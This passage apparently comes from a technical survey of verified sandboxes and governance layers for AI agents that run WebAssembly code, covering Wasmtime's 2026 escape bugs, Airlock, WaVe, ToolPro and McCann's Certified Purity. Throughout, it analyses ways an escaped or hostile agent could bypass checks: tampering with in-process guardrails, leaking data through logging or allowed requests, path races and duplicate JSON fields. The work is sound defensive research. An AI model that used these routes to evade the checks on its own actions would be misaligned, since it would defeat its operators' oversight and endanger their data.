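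vWasm is less exposed to this problem because its developers wrote the compiler and the proof in the same language, and F* checks them together. Cranelift's developers change an existing compiler frequently, so they need a separate mechanism to keep the proof current. The obvious one is continuous integration, a set of automatic checks that run on each proposed change before it becomes part of the program. If the verifier were among those checks, a developer who broke a lowering rule would get a counterexample before the change reached any user.

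Speed is not a serious obstacle. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, Arrival completed its full run in about ten minutes on a desktop computer, with 55 timeouts instead of 27. Writing specifications is the greater burden. If a developer adds a rule that uses a new helper function, someone has to specify what the function does. The check has to reject rules whose terms lack specifications, or new code would pass just because the verifier could not examine it. Arrival reduces this work by combining chains of rules automatically, but it still needed 160 handwritten specifications for the part of Cranelift it covers.

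### Errors that the proofs would not have caught

An up-to-date model would have caught one of the 11 errors, which was one of the two critical ones. The other critical error was in Winch, a newer compiler that Wasmtime's users have to select explicitly. Winch does not use Cranelift's lowering rules, so proofs about those rules do not apply to it. JuliaLang's copy of the advisory, *Wasmtime with Winch compiler backend on aarch64 may allow a sandbox-escaping memory* (2026), attributes the error to a wrong assumption about how Winch stores memory offsets. Turning on the Spectre protection would not have been enough to guard against this error, and users who could not upgrade had to switch to Cranelift.

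The three string errors were in the code that passes text between components, which are WebAssembly modules packaged so that programs written in different languages can work together. When two components store text in different encodings, Wasmtime converts it. The conversion code runs with the host's privileges and handles locations and lengths that the guest supplies. In one case, it wrote to a location from the guest without validating it. In another, it checked the wrong measure of length against the size of the memory. Correctly compiled guest code could have triggered either error, because the fault was in the host.

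The developers had individual tests for both valid and invalid strings, but their randomly generated tests used only valid ones. They believe that generating invalid strings as well could have exposed all three errors. They also had no continuous testing with generated programs on AArch64, because the Google service they use does not support that architecture. They do not know whether such testing would have found the errors there.

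One of the less severe errors is particularly relevant to agents. To save time, Wasmtime can reuse a region of memory for one guest after another. In certain configurations, it failed to clear the region properly, so the next guest could read what the previous one had left there. If an operator ran agents for two customers in turn, the second customer's agent might read the first customer's data without calling any host function, so the governance layer would have no request to check.

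### Since April

Wasmtime's developers have continued to find and fix vulnerabilities. Alex Crichton, who led the repairs in April, announced another security release in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30*, for vulnerabilities rated moderate at most. In *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, Crichton (2026) announced a fix for a high-severity vulnerability, and the developers delayed version 45.0.0 to include it. On 24 June, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53648 · Crates.Io · Wasmtime-Wasi* (2026) listed a medium-severity error in Wasmtime's implementation of the WASI host functions.

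Fixes can take a long time to reach users. *TEMP-0000000-72DB32*, an entry in the vulnerability tracker of the Linux distribution Debian, covers another Wasmtime advisory. It lists the package as fixed in Debian's newest development versions but still vulnerable in the trixie release, where it is based on Wasmtime 26.0.1. Even verifying every change to Cranelift would not help people who run an older version.

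In April, the maintainers promised to speed up adding the verifier to Wasmtime's repository, so that it would check every change to the lowering rules. VanHattum's team was already discussing a proposal to add Crocus there in September 2024, according to *Stream*, the archive of the project's messages. The tool's introductory page, Bytecode Alliance's *Crocus*, is now part of Wasmtime's source code. But Arrival was still in its own repository in April 2026. In a discussion archived in *Stream* that month, someone who tried to run it on Cranelift reported that it stopped at a term without a specification.

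It is unclear whether the verifier, Crocus, now runs on every change. Its presence in the source tree would not show that it is a required check. Operators who depend on the proof can look at the project's automatic checks to see whether one runs Crocus and whether a failure blocks the change.

### Airlock: placing the check where the agent cannot reach it

When the governance layer runs in the same process as the WebAssembly runtime, an escaped guest can tamper with it in the same ways as with the in-process guardrails described earlier. A single compiler error can therefore undermine several of the five premises at once. Operators can try to remove every such error, or they can place the governance layer where an escaped guest cannot reach it.

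*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. (It is unrelated to the proof checker called the Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*.) It runs the agent and its governance layer in two separate confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. In a confidential one, the processor also protects the memory from the physical computer's main operating system. Airlock is designed for Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture.

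The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. Its two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files, both lead to the second machine, the Airlock. When the agent tries to open a web page, the request travels through memory that only these two machines share. The Airlock checks the destination against the operator's policy and, if the policy allows it, opens the connection itself and passes the data back. It handles requests to open files similarly.

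Passwords and access keys also stay in the Airlock. The agent gets fake ones, and the Airlock replaces them with the real ones in requests to approved services. An agent that found another way onto the network would still lack the operator's credentials.

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls its machine's operating system. It can invent requests, ignore every rule inside that machine and write anything to the shared memory, but it still has to ask the Airlock for each file and connection. An error like those in Wasmtime would let an agent escape the runtime into the rest of its own machine, where the governance layer does not run. Son recommended something similar for Governed MCP, but proposed putting the whole system, including both the agent and the check, in one virtual machine.

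### What Airlock has to trust

Airlock removes the WebAssembly compiler, the rest of the agent's machine and the computer's main operating system from the trusted base. Its security depends instead on the processor, the low-level firmware that keeps the machines apart, and everything in the Airlock machine, including a complete Linux kernel, the program that checks network requests, the file policy engine, the code behind the two devices and the audit log. Abdollahi and colleagues added or changed about 12,600 lines of code, not all of it trusted, but the Linux kernel alone is far too large to meet Anderson's size requirement.

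The case for the design's security is a prose argument, with no formal proof. It depends on the Airlock handling hostile requests correctly, just as a WebAssembly sandbox depends on its host functions to do so. The shared memory makes this harder because it allows the same kind of race between check and use, unless the code behind the devices copies each request before checking it.

The evidence from the prototype is also limited. No processor with Arm's technology was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built it, so they tested its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a small board that imitates the missing hardware features in software. These tests show that ordinary agents can work with the design, but they do not test the hardware isolation its security depends on. On 12 tasks, each repeated six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, mainly because local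 operations were slower. It rose to 95.0 seconds with an optional external record of the agent's actions that an attacker could not rewrite later.

The guarantee also doesn't cover information that an agent could leak through the timing of its operations, or misuse of a service that the policy allows. Misuse is a serious risk because the network policy filters by destination and type of web request. If `team-inbox` and a stranger's inbox belonged to the same approved mail service, a policy that listed only the service would permit messages to both.

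Telling the two apart requires a check on the tool call itself, such as the one in front of `send`. Abdollahi and colleagues say their design can be combined with such policies. But if that check ran in the agent's machine, an agent that escaped its sandbox could avoid it again, so the operator would have to move the check into the Airlock too. The check would then have to interpret requests from a hostile agent, and an error in its code could expose the policy and credentials that the second machine was built to protect.

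## WaVe: verifying the host functions

A host function runs outside the sandbox with all of the host's permissions, but the guest chooses its arguments, such as an index into linear memory, a length or a path. When a host function reads a file into a buffer, the operating system writes the bytes to whatever address in the process the function supplies, because it does not track which addresses belong to which guest. A verified compiler such as vWasm cannot prevent mistakes in host functions because it does not compile the host's code.

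In 2023, Evan Johnson, first author of the VeriWasm paper, and colleagues presented WaVe, a runtime with verified host functions, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. WaVe provides WASI's 45 functions, plus a proposed set for networking, on Linux and macOS. An automatic verifier checks that no function gives a guest access to memory, files or network addresses that the host has not assigned to it.

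### Two mistakes in host code

Native Client, an older sandbox from Google, had a function that copied data into memory shared with the guest. It refused a request if offset + length was greater than the size of that memory. But a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and a sum that needs more bits overflows, wrapping round to a small value. A guest could therefore pass the check with a large enough length and reach memory that belonged to the runtime or to another sandbox. Johnson and colleagues found similar overflows in two WebAssembly runtimes, WAMR and Wasmer.

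Wasmer's function for deleting a folder was also faulty. It copied the path from the guest, checked that it lay inside the guest's root folder, and stored the translated result in a variable called `host_path`. It then passed the original path to the operating system instead of `host_path`, so a guest could delete folders outside its root. Eight other functions in Wasmer followed the same procedure correctly. Complete mediation failed here despite the check because the deletion used a different path from the one the check had approved.

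### Effects and their conditions

WaVe is written in Rust, and its developers verify it with Prusti. This tool reads preconditions and postconditions that developers attach to Rust functions and tries to prove them automatically. To keep the proofs manageable, Johnson and colleagues model only the parts of a system call that matter for security, which they call its effects. Their contract for `read`, which copies n bytes from an open file to the address buf, is roughly:

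after read(fd, buf, n): T′ = T + MemWrite(buf, n)

T is the trace, a list of the effects that have occurred so far, and T′ is the trace after the call. The trace exists only in the proof, and code can add to it but never remove anything. WaVe has seven kinds of effect, and a single policy file sets the conditions on them. The main ones are:

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Read or write n bytes of memory at address p | The bytes lie inside the guest's linear memory, and no sum in the check overflows. |
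| Access a path | The path starts from the guest's root folder, never climbs above it, and contains no link that the system call would follow. |
| Create a socket | It uses TCP or UDP over IPv4. |
| Connect to an address | The address and port are on the guest's allow-list. |

The condition on sockets also blocks an indirect way out of the sandbox, because it rules out the sockets that programs on the same machine use to communicate with each other.

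For each host function h and all arguments a, the verifier has to prove:

{ safe(T) and wf(ctx) } h(ctx, a) { safe(T′) and wf(ctx′) }

If the conditions on the left hold before the call, those on the right hold after it. A trace is safe if every effect in it meets its condition. The context, ctx, is the host's record of one guest, including the location of the guest's memory and its allow-list. For the context to be well-formed (wf), host functions must not have changed that location or the allow-list, among other requirements. This establishes part of the protected-check premise, because the guest cannot use a host function to alter the list used in later checks.

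The trace starts empty and is therefore safe. Since each call keeps it safe, it stays safe through any sequence of calls with any arguments. This is robust safety, as in Iris-Wasm, but proving it here requires no definition of WebAssembly. The proof treats the guest as a source of arbitrary calls and relies on a verified compiler, or a checker such as VeriWasm, to confine the guest's own instructions.

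### One file read, step by step

The small module in the first section called `read_file` for the ten-byte path at index 0, with up to 4,096 bytes of the file to go at index 1,024. WASI divides this work between one function that opens a file and another that reads it. The steps below combine them and apply WaVe's conditions. Suppose the guest's linear memory has 65,536 bytes and starts at address 5,000,000,000. (WaVe actually reserves 4 GB for each guest and blocks access to the next 4 GB, but the checks work the same way.)

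1. **Copy the path.** The path ends at index 0 + 10 = 10, which is inside the memory. The host function copies the ten bytes, `work/notes`, into its own memory, so the guest can no longer change them.

2. **Resolve the path.** The function replaces every symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path. If `work` were a link to a folder of keys elsewhere on the disk, `work/notes` would look harmless but lead outside the root. The function then tracks the depth below the root after each part of the path. For `work/notes` the depths are 1 and 2. For `work/../../keys/admin`, where `..` means one folder up, they are 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1. The final depth is positive, but the path has left the root on the way, so the function refuses it.

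3. **Open the file.** The function calls `openat`, which opens a path relative to a given folder, in this case the guest's root. The contract for `openat` adds a path access to the trace, and the verifier must show that the path meets the condition in the table.

4. **Translate and check the buffer.** Index 1,024 becomes address 5,000,001,024. The buffer ends at 5,000,005,120, well before the end of the guest's memory at 5,000,065,536.

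5. **Read the file.** The function calls `read`, whose contract adds a write of 4,096 bytes at 5,000,001,024 to the trace. It then returns the number of bytes read, or an error code in WASI's format.

Suppose the guest requests 4,294,967,000 bytes instead of 4,096. The buffer would end at index 4,294,968,024, but a 32-bit sum wraps round to 728. A check like the one in Native Client would compare 728 with 65,536 and allow the request. WaVe also requires the sum to be at least as large as the starting index, 1,024. Since 728 is smaller, the function returns an error without calling the operating system.

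The host function makes these comparisons each time it runs. When the developers verify the code, Prusti proves that the comparisons are sufficient for every index and length a guest could supply. If a developer left out the comparison that detects overflow, verification would fail.

Prusti would also reject the Wasmer mistake. WaVe's path-resolution function has a postcondition that the resolved path lies inside the guest's root. If a developer passed the original path to `openat` instead, Prusti could not prove that it lies inside the root.

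As with vWasm, the code can be safe without being entirely correct. The verifier proves that the resolved path contains no link that the system call would follow, without having to show that path resolution is correct. A bug in the resolving code could therefore open the wrong file inside the root, but never a file outside it. The bounds check is also stricter than WebAssembly's own rule. As published, it requires a buffer to end before the last address, so it would refuse 4,096 bytes at index 61,440 even though they fit exactly in a 65,536-byte memory.

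### What WaVe still trusts

The verifier checks the runtime against the policy and the descriptions of system calls, but it cannot check whether the policy and descriptions are correct. The policy is 43 lines long and the system-call descriptions are 567. Another 227 lines define the trace and related concepts, and 548 lines make up for features that Prusti lacked, such as operations on individual bits. Johnson and colleagues give a total of 1,357 lines, but these figures add up to 1,385.

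Even a 43-line policy needs careful reading. Read literally, the paper's formula for path depth covers every part of a path except the last step, so it would accept `work/../..`, which leaves the root only at that step. The accompanying text makes clear that the rule should cover the whole path, so this is probably a slip in the paper and not in the code. But if the policy file contained the same slip, Prusti would enforce the faulty condition without reporting an error.

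Johnson and colleagues tested the system-call descriptions with randomly generated inputs. For calls that write directly to a guest's memory, their tool first blocked access to nearly all the process's memory except the bytes the description allowed the call to touch, so that any other access would produce an error. After running each test program for 24 hours, they had found no mistakes in the descriptions and one bug in the trusted code that shuts a sandbox down. The bug left a folder open, which could eventually exhaust the host's supply of file handles but did not break isolation.

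The trusted base also includes Prusti, the Rust compiler, the operating system, and the system's loader, which brings the compiled guest into memory. The guarantee covers only specified effects. If a developer used a library function that deletes files and whose effect nobody had specified, the trace would probably not record the deletion.

Two of WaVe's assumptions are particularly relevant to agents: the guest runs in a single thread, and no other program uses its root folder. WaVe resolves a path before it opens the file, and between those steps another process could replace an ordinary folder with a link to somewhere else. A second agent that shares the working folder could do this, as could a single agent with a separate shell tool.

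The root folder also must not contain special files such as Linux's `/proc/self/mem`, which gives access to the memory of the running process. A guest able to write to that file could alter the host's memory through what looks like a permitted file access.

WaVe limits which resources a guest can reach but not how heavily it uses them. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) found that runtimes lack effective limits on usage. A malicious guest can use ordinary file functions to take up so much of the disk's capacity that other programs' reads and writes almost stop. Each of these file accesses could satisfy WaVe's conditions.

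### Speed and proof effort

Johnson and colleagues compared WaVe with version 0.31.0 of Wasmtime. They measured five individual host functions against direct system calls. They then compared the total time that complete programs spent in host functions with the time spent in the operating system alone.

| | WaVe | Wasmtime |
|---|---|---|
| Five individual host functions | 1.1 to 4.07 times as long (mean 2.16) | 1.61 to 3.69 times as long (mean 2.43) |
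| SQLite, a database | 1.11 times as long | 1.59 times as long |

WaVe was slower than Wasmtime only for the two functions that resolve paths, which programs call much less often than they read or write. On all seven complete programs, it spent less time in host functions than Wasmtime did. The developers attribute WaVe's speed mainly to its simple code, which they wrote to make verification easier and which the Rust compiler could optimise well. Wasmtime also had some overhead from supporting asynchronous calls, which WaVe doesn't support. The comparison used an old version of Wasmtime, so it shows that verified host functions can be fast, but not how WaVe would compare with today's runtimes.

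The runtime has 4,646 lines of verified code and 1,261 lines of proof. The contracts that developers attach to its functions total about 300 lines, or roughly one for every 17 lines of code. This proof effort is far less than Iris-Wasm required for its stack module, mainly because the properties are simpler and an automatic solver does most of the reasoning.

Johnson and colleagues estimate in the instructions for WaVe's code that verifying the whole runtime takes 30 to 60 minutes. That is slow for a check that should run after every change, but a different verifier could help. *Flux* (2022) presents a tool that adds logical conditions to Rust's types, so that a type can require, for example, a number to be smaller than a given length. Its developers re-verified the four WaVe modules with the most demanding contracts. Function specifications shrank from 221 lines to 100, and the 28 lines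 of loop annotations for Prusti became unnecessary. Verification time for these modules fell from 28.7 to 4.5 seconds.

WaVe itself remains a research prototype. Johnson and colleagues last updated its repository in October 2023.

### Adding an agent's rules

WaVe's network policy specifies addresses and ports, so, like Airlock's, it cannot distinguish `team-inbox` from another inbox on the same mail server. To distinguish them, an operator would need a new effect that describes the tool call.

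Johnson and colleagues explain how to extend WaVe. A developer defines the effect, adds it to the description of every function that can cause it, and then adds checks until the verifier accepts the code. For the agent's `send`, the contract could make the governance layer's decision a precondition:

before send(dest, body): the last entry in T is Verdict(dest, body, allow)

after send(dest, body): T′ = T + Send(dest, body)

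The function that requests a decision from the governance layer would add the `Verdict` entry to the trace. A host function that sent a message despite a denial would fail verification, because the last entry would be a denial. A host function that checked one destination and sent to another would also fail. Each approval would cover only one message, because after a send the last entry is no longer a verdict.

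As in the Iris-Wasm sketch, the condition has to hold before the message leaves, not just when the function returns.

This contract works whether the governance layer applies an exact rule or consults a language model, because the proof uses only the recorded answer. The proof does not establish that the answer is right.

Enforcing the limit of ten messages an hour takes more work. WaVe's effects do not include reading the clock, so the developer would have to add that first. The trace disappears when the program is compiled, so the host also needs a runtime counter and a proof that it always matches the number of recent `Send` entries. The counter fits naturally in the host's context, where the existing proof already protects the allow-list.

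WaVe's definition of a well-formed context requires the allow-list to stay fixed after the host sets it. Letting an operator remove an address while the agent is running would therefore require changing the proof to use a weaker condition, under which only the operator's own update function may change the list.

WaVe proves properties that hold before and after every host call, so it cannot express the rule that a guest eventually closes every file it opens. For the same reason, it could not prove that an agent eventually reports every purchase. The operator could instead require the report before the purchase and write that rule in the same way as the contract for `send`.

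### ToolPro: one function to verify

Every function with an effect adds contracts to write and checks to prove, so a smaller interface should mean less work. ToolPro, the system from Liu and colleagues in which agents submit small programs, gives those programs a single host function:

CALL(e, a, eff)

Here e names a web service operation, a holds its arguments, and eff is either READ or WRITE, depending on whether the operation changes anything at the service. The host compares eff with the label declared for that operation. The program has no other access to files or the network.

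In ToolPro's algorithm, little code would need the contract. When a program calls CALL, the host either sends a request to the service or returns a stored result. It stores the results of completed WRITE operations so that it does not repeat those operations if a faulty program has to run again after a repair. The host sends requests through a routine called EMIT, which the algorithm calls in only two places, one for READ and one for WRITE. If EMIT had a precondition like the one for `send`, the verifier would have to check only those two calls, however many operations the agent could use. Returning a stored result has no new effect, so it would not need a new verdict.

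Nobody has verified ToolPro in this way. Liu and colleagues give a short proof that repeated runs of the algorithm send each completed WRITE at most once. The proof does not cover their Python host program, which uses Wasmtime to run the agent's code. Prusti could not check that program as it stands, because Prusti works on Rust.

Using a single function also shifts some of the difficulty to interpreting its arguments. In WASI, a path and a length are separate arguments with fixed meanings. ToolPro can pass the arguments for any operation as JSON text, so the governance layer has to interpret that text exactly as the service does. If a message had two `to` fields, the governance layer might read the first and the service the second. The message would then go to a destination that the governance layer hadn't approved, even though both programs received identical bytes.

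The check can't rely on the labels alone either, because a READ can disclose information even though it leaves the service's data unchanged. For example, an agent could send the password from `work/notes` to an outside service in a search query. A governance layer that examined only WRITE operations would miss this.

ToolPro also has a second route to the same services. The agent calls operations one at a time when a program would take longer or when repairs fail. In 15 runs without earlier timing data, ToolPro chose the program route 12 times. A proof about CALL would not apply to the other three runs, so the operator would have to place the same check behind both routes.

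### The component model

WebAssembly's component model offers another way to reduce the work. *Write Once, Instrument Anywhere* (2026), a paper on tools for monitoring WebAssembly programs, describes how components exchange typed values such as strings and lists without sharing memory. The runtime generates code that copies each value from one component to the other, following conversion rules called the canonical ABI. A governance layer built as a component would receive a destination as a string, not as an index and a length, so its developers would not need to write bounds checks for every function.

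The runtime's copying code still has to make those checks. The three string errors that Wasmtime's developers fixed in April 2026 were in code of this kind. A verified version would benefit every component that runs on it, but no proof comparable to WaVe's appears to have been published for a component-model host. PulseEngine, a project for safety-critical systems, advertises a component toolchain with "formally verified components", but no independent review appears to have confirmed this claim.

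A proof would also need an exact definition of the conversion rules. An early draft of a formal specification, *WebAssembly Component Model*, dates from January 2023, but the *Canonical ABI Explainer* still presents the rules informally as Python code. In *The Road to Component Model 1.0* (2026), the Bytecode Alliance lists a stable, formally specified version as a future goal.

The same plan would move some of the code that converts text between encodings out of the runtime and into the guest. An error in that code could then damage the guest's own memory, but the sandbox would prevent it from damaging the host's memory.

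## Certified purity: restricting what an agent's code can import

In WaVe and ToolPro, the guest calls host functions that cause effects, so developers have to put a check before each one. In *Certified Purity*, McCann removes the guest's access to those functions. The code for each step of a workflow can only return descriptions of effects, and a separate program checks the descriptions and carries out the effects.

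### Workflow steps that return requests

McCann designed this architecture for Mashin, a platform for workflows that combine language models with tools. The code for one step is called an executor. Its main function has roughly this type:

plan: configuration × context → (result, list of directives) or an error

A directive is a record that describes one effect, such as a web request with its address and body, a file operation or a call to a language model. Creating the record changes nothing outside the program. To send the notes from the earlier example, an executor would first return a directive to read `work/notes`. A later step's executor would receive the contents and return a directive for a web request containing them.

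When an executor finishes, the directive interpreter processes the executor's list of directives. For each one, it compares the executor's trust level with the level required, checks permissions, confirms that the workflow is in the right phase, and runs any further checks the operator has installed. If any check fails, processing stops. Otherwise, the interpreter performs the effect, validates the result, and adds an entry to a tamper-evident record.

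### The theorem and its premise

The main theorem, governance completeness, is the formula quoted in the first section:

□ ∀d. (effect_performed(d) → governance_checked(d))

In words, whenever the system has performed the effect that a directive d describes, the governance layer has checked d. McCann lists a further theorem, "no ungoverned effects", by which the system can never reach a moment when a directive has been performed but not checked. By the rules of temporal logic, this is equivalent to the first statement.

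The proof assumes that every function an executor can reach is pure, meaning that it computes a result and does nothing else. McCann calls this assumption the pure module constraint. It implies that every effect must come from the interpreter, which checks each directive before acting on it.

If the premise is false and an executor can open a network connection itself, it could send the notes without returning a directive, and the interpreter would have nothing to check. The formula would still be literally true, because d ranges over directives and this effect has no directive. So the formula rules out bypass only if executors are pure.

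### Why checking imports failed on the Erlang virtual machine

Mashin runs on BEAM, the virtual machine for the languages Erlang and Elixir. It originally enforced purity by checking which modules an executor imported and rejecting any that gave access to files, networks or other outside resources. This catches accidents, but a BEAM program can call a function without importing its module by assembling the function's name as text while it runs. McCann lists four other ways around the analysis: evaluating text as source code, loading a native library, starting an external program, and loading new compiled modules.

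An analyser can search for known patterns of this kind, but the function's name may not exist until the program runs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will cause an effect. An analyser could reject every program that might cause one, but McCann argues that on BEAM this would also reject most legitimate executors.

### A whitelist of imports

McCann's replacement compiles executors to WebAssembly, where a module must declare every outside function it can call. An executor may import only the functions on the operator's whitelist W. Some of these process data, for example by parsing text or reading the context the host supplied. Ten others build directives and append them to the output list. For instance, `directive_http_request` records a web request but does not send it. WASI's file and network functions are not on the whitelist, so a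 module that imports one fails the check without any special rule.

The structural purity theorem states that every executor whose imports all lie in W satisfies the pure module constraint. McCann's argument is short:

1. A WebAssembly module can call only its own functions and its imports.
2. Every import is in W.
3. Every function in W is pure.
4. A function that only computes and calls pure functions is itself pure.

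Calls through a table must be checked separately because the guest chooses the target at run time. McCann argues that the table can contain only the module's own functions and functions from W. This depends partly on the host, which can also add functions to a table that a module exports. Those additions do not appear in the list of imports.

McCann takes the first step, the confinement premise, from the WebAssembly specification, whereas Iris-Wasm derives its isolation results from a formal definition in a proof assistant. McCann's argument depends only on what an executor's code imports, so it covers executors that nobody has written yet. This is an advance over searching BEAM programs for suspicious calls.

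### From compiled module to running executor

The build process extracts the imports from the compiled module and classifies each one. If every import is on the whitelist, it creates a record containing the imports, their classifications and the conclusion "pure". McCann calls this record a purity proof, though it contains no logical derivation.

The build process then computes a SHA-256 hash of the module and another of the record. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A certifier signs the two hashes with a private key. The resulting certificate contains the hashes, the signature and details such as the date and the whitelist version.

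Before an executor runs, the runtime gate carries out six checks and rejects the executor at the first failure:

1. The signature is valid for the hashes of this module and this record.
2. The module's hash matches the one in the certificate.
3. The record's hash matches the one in the certificate.
4. The imports in the module, which the gate extracts again, match those in the record.
5. Every import is on the current whitelist.
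6. The record's conclusion is "pure".

If an attacker added an import to a certified module, the module's hash would change and the certificate would no longer match. McCann proves this assuming that nobody can forge the signature or find two files with the same hash.

On the operator's own machine, steps 4 and 5 are enough to restrict the imports. The signature mainly shows who approved the module. Someone who stole the certifier's key could sign any module, but the gate would still extract its imports and reject the module if any were forbidden. McCann's warning that the thief could circumvent the gate entirely therefore overstates the danger.

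It matters more to another organisation that receives the results. McCann proposes sending that organisation an attestation record, which contains the certificate, the list of imports and a description of the runtime, signed with the runtime's key. The record does not include the module, so the recipient can't repeat step 4 without obtaining a copy. A dishonest operator could also sign a false description of the runtime. McCann leaves open whether the guarantee holds for a whole workflow when one organisation's part calls another's.

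### What the permitted functions do

The gate compares names, so it can establish that an executor calls nothing except, say, `log`, but not what the host's code for `log` does. This limitation matters in McCann's own implementation.

The paper traces an executor named `call`, which requests another workflow. The executor imports only `get_input_len`, `get_input`, `set_output` and `log`, none of which is among the ten functions that build directives. It instead returns directives to the interpreter as JSON text through `set_output`, which is safe as long as the interpreter checks them in the same way. `log` copies a message from the guest's memory into the runtime's log.

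The verifier classifies `log` as "pure_logging". But under McCann's definition, a pure function must communicate no information to external systems, and the argument that every function in W is pure covers six kinds of function but not logging. The leak through `log` described in the first section is therefore possible here too. The executor would pass all six checks at the gate, and the interpreter would have no directive to check.

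A simple fix is to remove `log` from the whitelist or turn it into a directive. The operator would still need evidence about the remaining functions, which currently comes from code review. Even `set_output` receives a location and a length from the guest, so its code needs the kind of bounds check that WaVe's developers verify.

### What "certified" means

McCann states that "certified" refers to the gate's mechanical check of certificates and not to a proof in Rocq or Lean. McCann leaves the formalisation of the paper's own pen-and-paper theorems to future work. The whole case therefore combines several kinds of evidence:

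| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| This module imports only permitted functions | Mechanical check before the module first runs |
| Modules with only permitted imports are pure | Pen-and-paper theorem |
| The permitted functions are pure | Written argument and code review |
| In a formal model, governance precedes effects | Machine-checked Rocq proof |
| The running system follows the model | Random tests and some generated code |

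*Certified Purity* cites a companion paper, *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026), for the proof of governance completeness. The companion paper's main text argues for separating computation from effects, but it contains neither the temporal formula nor the definitions that *Certified Purity* attributes to it. The closest machine-checked result is in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026), and it concerns a different property.

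### What the Rocq proofs cover

The Rocq development represents a program as an interaction tree. Each node of the tree is a final result, a silent step of computation, or an event with one branch for every possible answer. An executor's tree may contain only directive events, of which there are 14 kinds, including web requests, file operations and shell commands. A handler h turns each directive into actual input and output (I/O). The governance operator G wraps the handler as follows:

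```
G(h)(d) =
  ok <- pre_governance
  if ok:  r <- h(d)
          post_governance
          return r
  else:   loop forever without I/O
```

The main theorem is that, for every handler h and every program t, running t through G(h) produces a tree that satisfies the predicate `gov_safe`. The predicate uses a flag that starts as false. A governance event sets the flag to true, and an I/O event is allowed only when the flag is true. McCann also proves that a tree beginning with I/O fails the predicate, so the predicate does not hold for every tree.

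As printed in *Mechanized Foundations*, `gov_safe` does not require a program to obey a refusal. A governance event sets the flag to true even if the answer is a refusal, and the flag then stays true, so a program that asked once and was refused could send a thousand messages and still satisfy `gov_safe`. The operator G never runs the handler after a refusal, and a separate theorem about a model of the interpreter establishes that a denied directive causes no I/O. But the main theorem would also hold for an operator that did run the handler after a refusal.

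*Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) gives a stricter definition under the same name, in which the flag becomes false after a refusal and after every I/O event. The theorem cannot hold for every handler under that definition, because a handler that performed two I/O operations for one directive would perform the second while the flag was false. The proof assistant probably checked the looser version, since *Mechanized Foundations* prints that version as Rocq code.

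The predicate also cannot compare arguments, because its governance events record the stage of the check, such as "trust" or "permission", but not the directive. It therefore cannot distinguish a system that checks and sends the same message from one that checks a message to `team-inbox` and sends another to a stranger. The more detailed model of the interpreter bases each decision on the kind of directive and the executor's trust level. It can express a rule that bars untrusted code from making web requests, but the published description includes no rule about destinations.

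The Rocq proofs assume purity. By definition, an executor's tree can contain only directives, so the model cannot represent an executor that opens a network connection itself. *Certified Purity* is meant to justify this assumption for real code, but nobody has proved in Rocq that a WebAssembly module with permitted imports corresponds to such a tree.

*Mechanized Foundations* also contains machine-checked proofs that the governance result extends to workflows that call other workflows, and that the platform's basic operations can simulate any Turing machine. Two other main results are proved only on paper: a standard form for workflows, and the claim that some tasks require a component whose behaviour the system cannot predict. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026) adds a machine-checked proof that a permitted program computes the same result with governance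 as without it.

*Algebraic Semantics* extends the safety result to any governance operator that satisfies three axioms, one of which is `gov_safe`. Under its theorem `no_ambient_effects`, a program without capabilities can emit only "observability" directives. The tests in *Mechanized Foundations* require that directives to record a step, broadcast a message or emit an event are never denied, whatever the trust level. If a broadcast can reach an outsider, a program without capabilities can disclose data through a check that always approves the broadcast.

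The papers report 454 theorems with no gaps in their proofs. The account that hosts the code, mashin-live, lists 548. The difference may come from later additions, but neither total measures how strong the result is. McCann classifies only 30 of the 454 as core results.

### Testing the runtime against the model

To connect the model with the running system, McCann translated the Rocq specification of the interpreter by hand into a 148-line reference program. Tests then compared this program's decisions with those of the BEAM runtime, using 10,000 random inputs for each of seven properties. After one repair, the tests found no disagreements.

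The repair followed an error on the 188th input. The runtime denied a shell command that the specification allowed, because one part of the system used a name for the permission that another part did not recognise. This was a useful find, but the fault did not let a forbidden action through.

McCann compares the method with the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel. But seL4's developers proved that the kernel's C code refines its specification, while McCann relies on testing for most of the runtime. *Mechanized Foundations* is also inconsistent about what the tests compared. Its description of the method includes the BEAM runtime in the comparison, but its list of limitations mentions only the Rocq model and the reference program.

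McCann also uses Rocq to generate OCaml code for some governance decisions, and the runtime loads that code as a native library. This avoids the errors of translating that part by hand, but users have to trust the generator and the connection between OCaml and BEAM.

### Five trusted components

*Certified Purity* lists five components that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold:

1. Wasmtime, which runs the modules.
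2. The code of the permitted host functions.
3. The whitelist, which must contain only pure functions.
4. The gate, which must perform its checks correctly and be the only way to start an executor.
5. The directive interpreter, which must apply the governance checks before performing an effect.

This list makes the claim much easier to assess and shows how much the paper assumes. One of McCann's theorems, gate completeness, states that every WebAssembly executor that enters the governance pipeline has a valid certificate. Its proof relies on the fourth item, the assumption that nothing can bypass the gate. The first item covers the faithful-runtime premise, and the sandbox escapes that Wasmtime's developers fixed in April 2026 show that this premise can fail.

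Mashin still runs some executors directly on BEAM, including all those written in Elixir, which has no compiler to WebAssembly. McCann limits the guarantee to executions in which every executor has a certificate. That may not be enough if other workflows share the same virtual machine, because a hostile BEAM executor that could load new code might replace the interpreter or the gate. Moving the parts that cause effects into a separate operating-system process would help, but McCann proposes this only as future work.

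Some directives also start other programs. For example, the `code` executor returns a request to evaluate code, which the interpreter checks. The evaluated code may then cause many effects, and whether anyone checks them depends on where the code runs. McCann notes that external Python or JavaScript code needs its own compilation and certification.

McCann counts an executor as pure even if it hides a password in the address of an allowed web request, and leaves that problem to the governance checks.

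### Measurements

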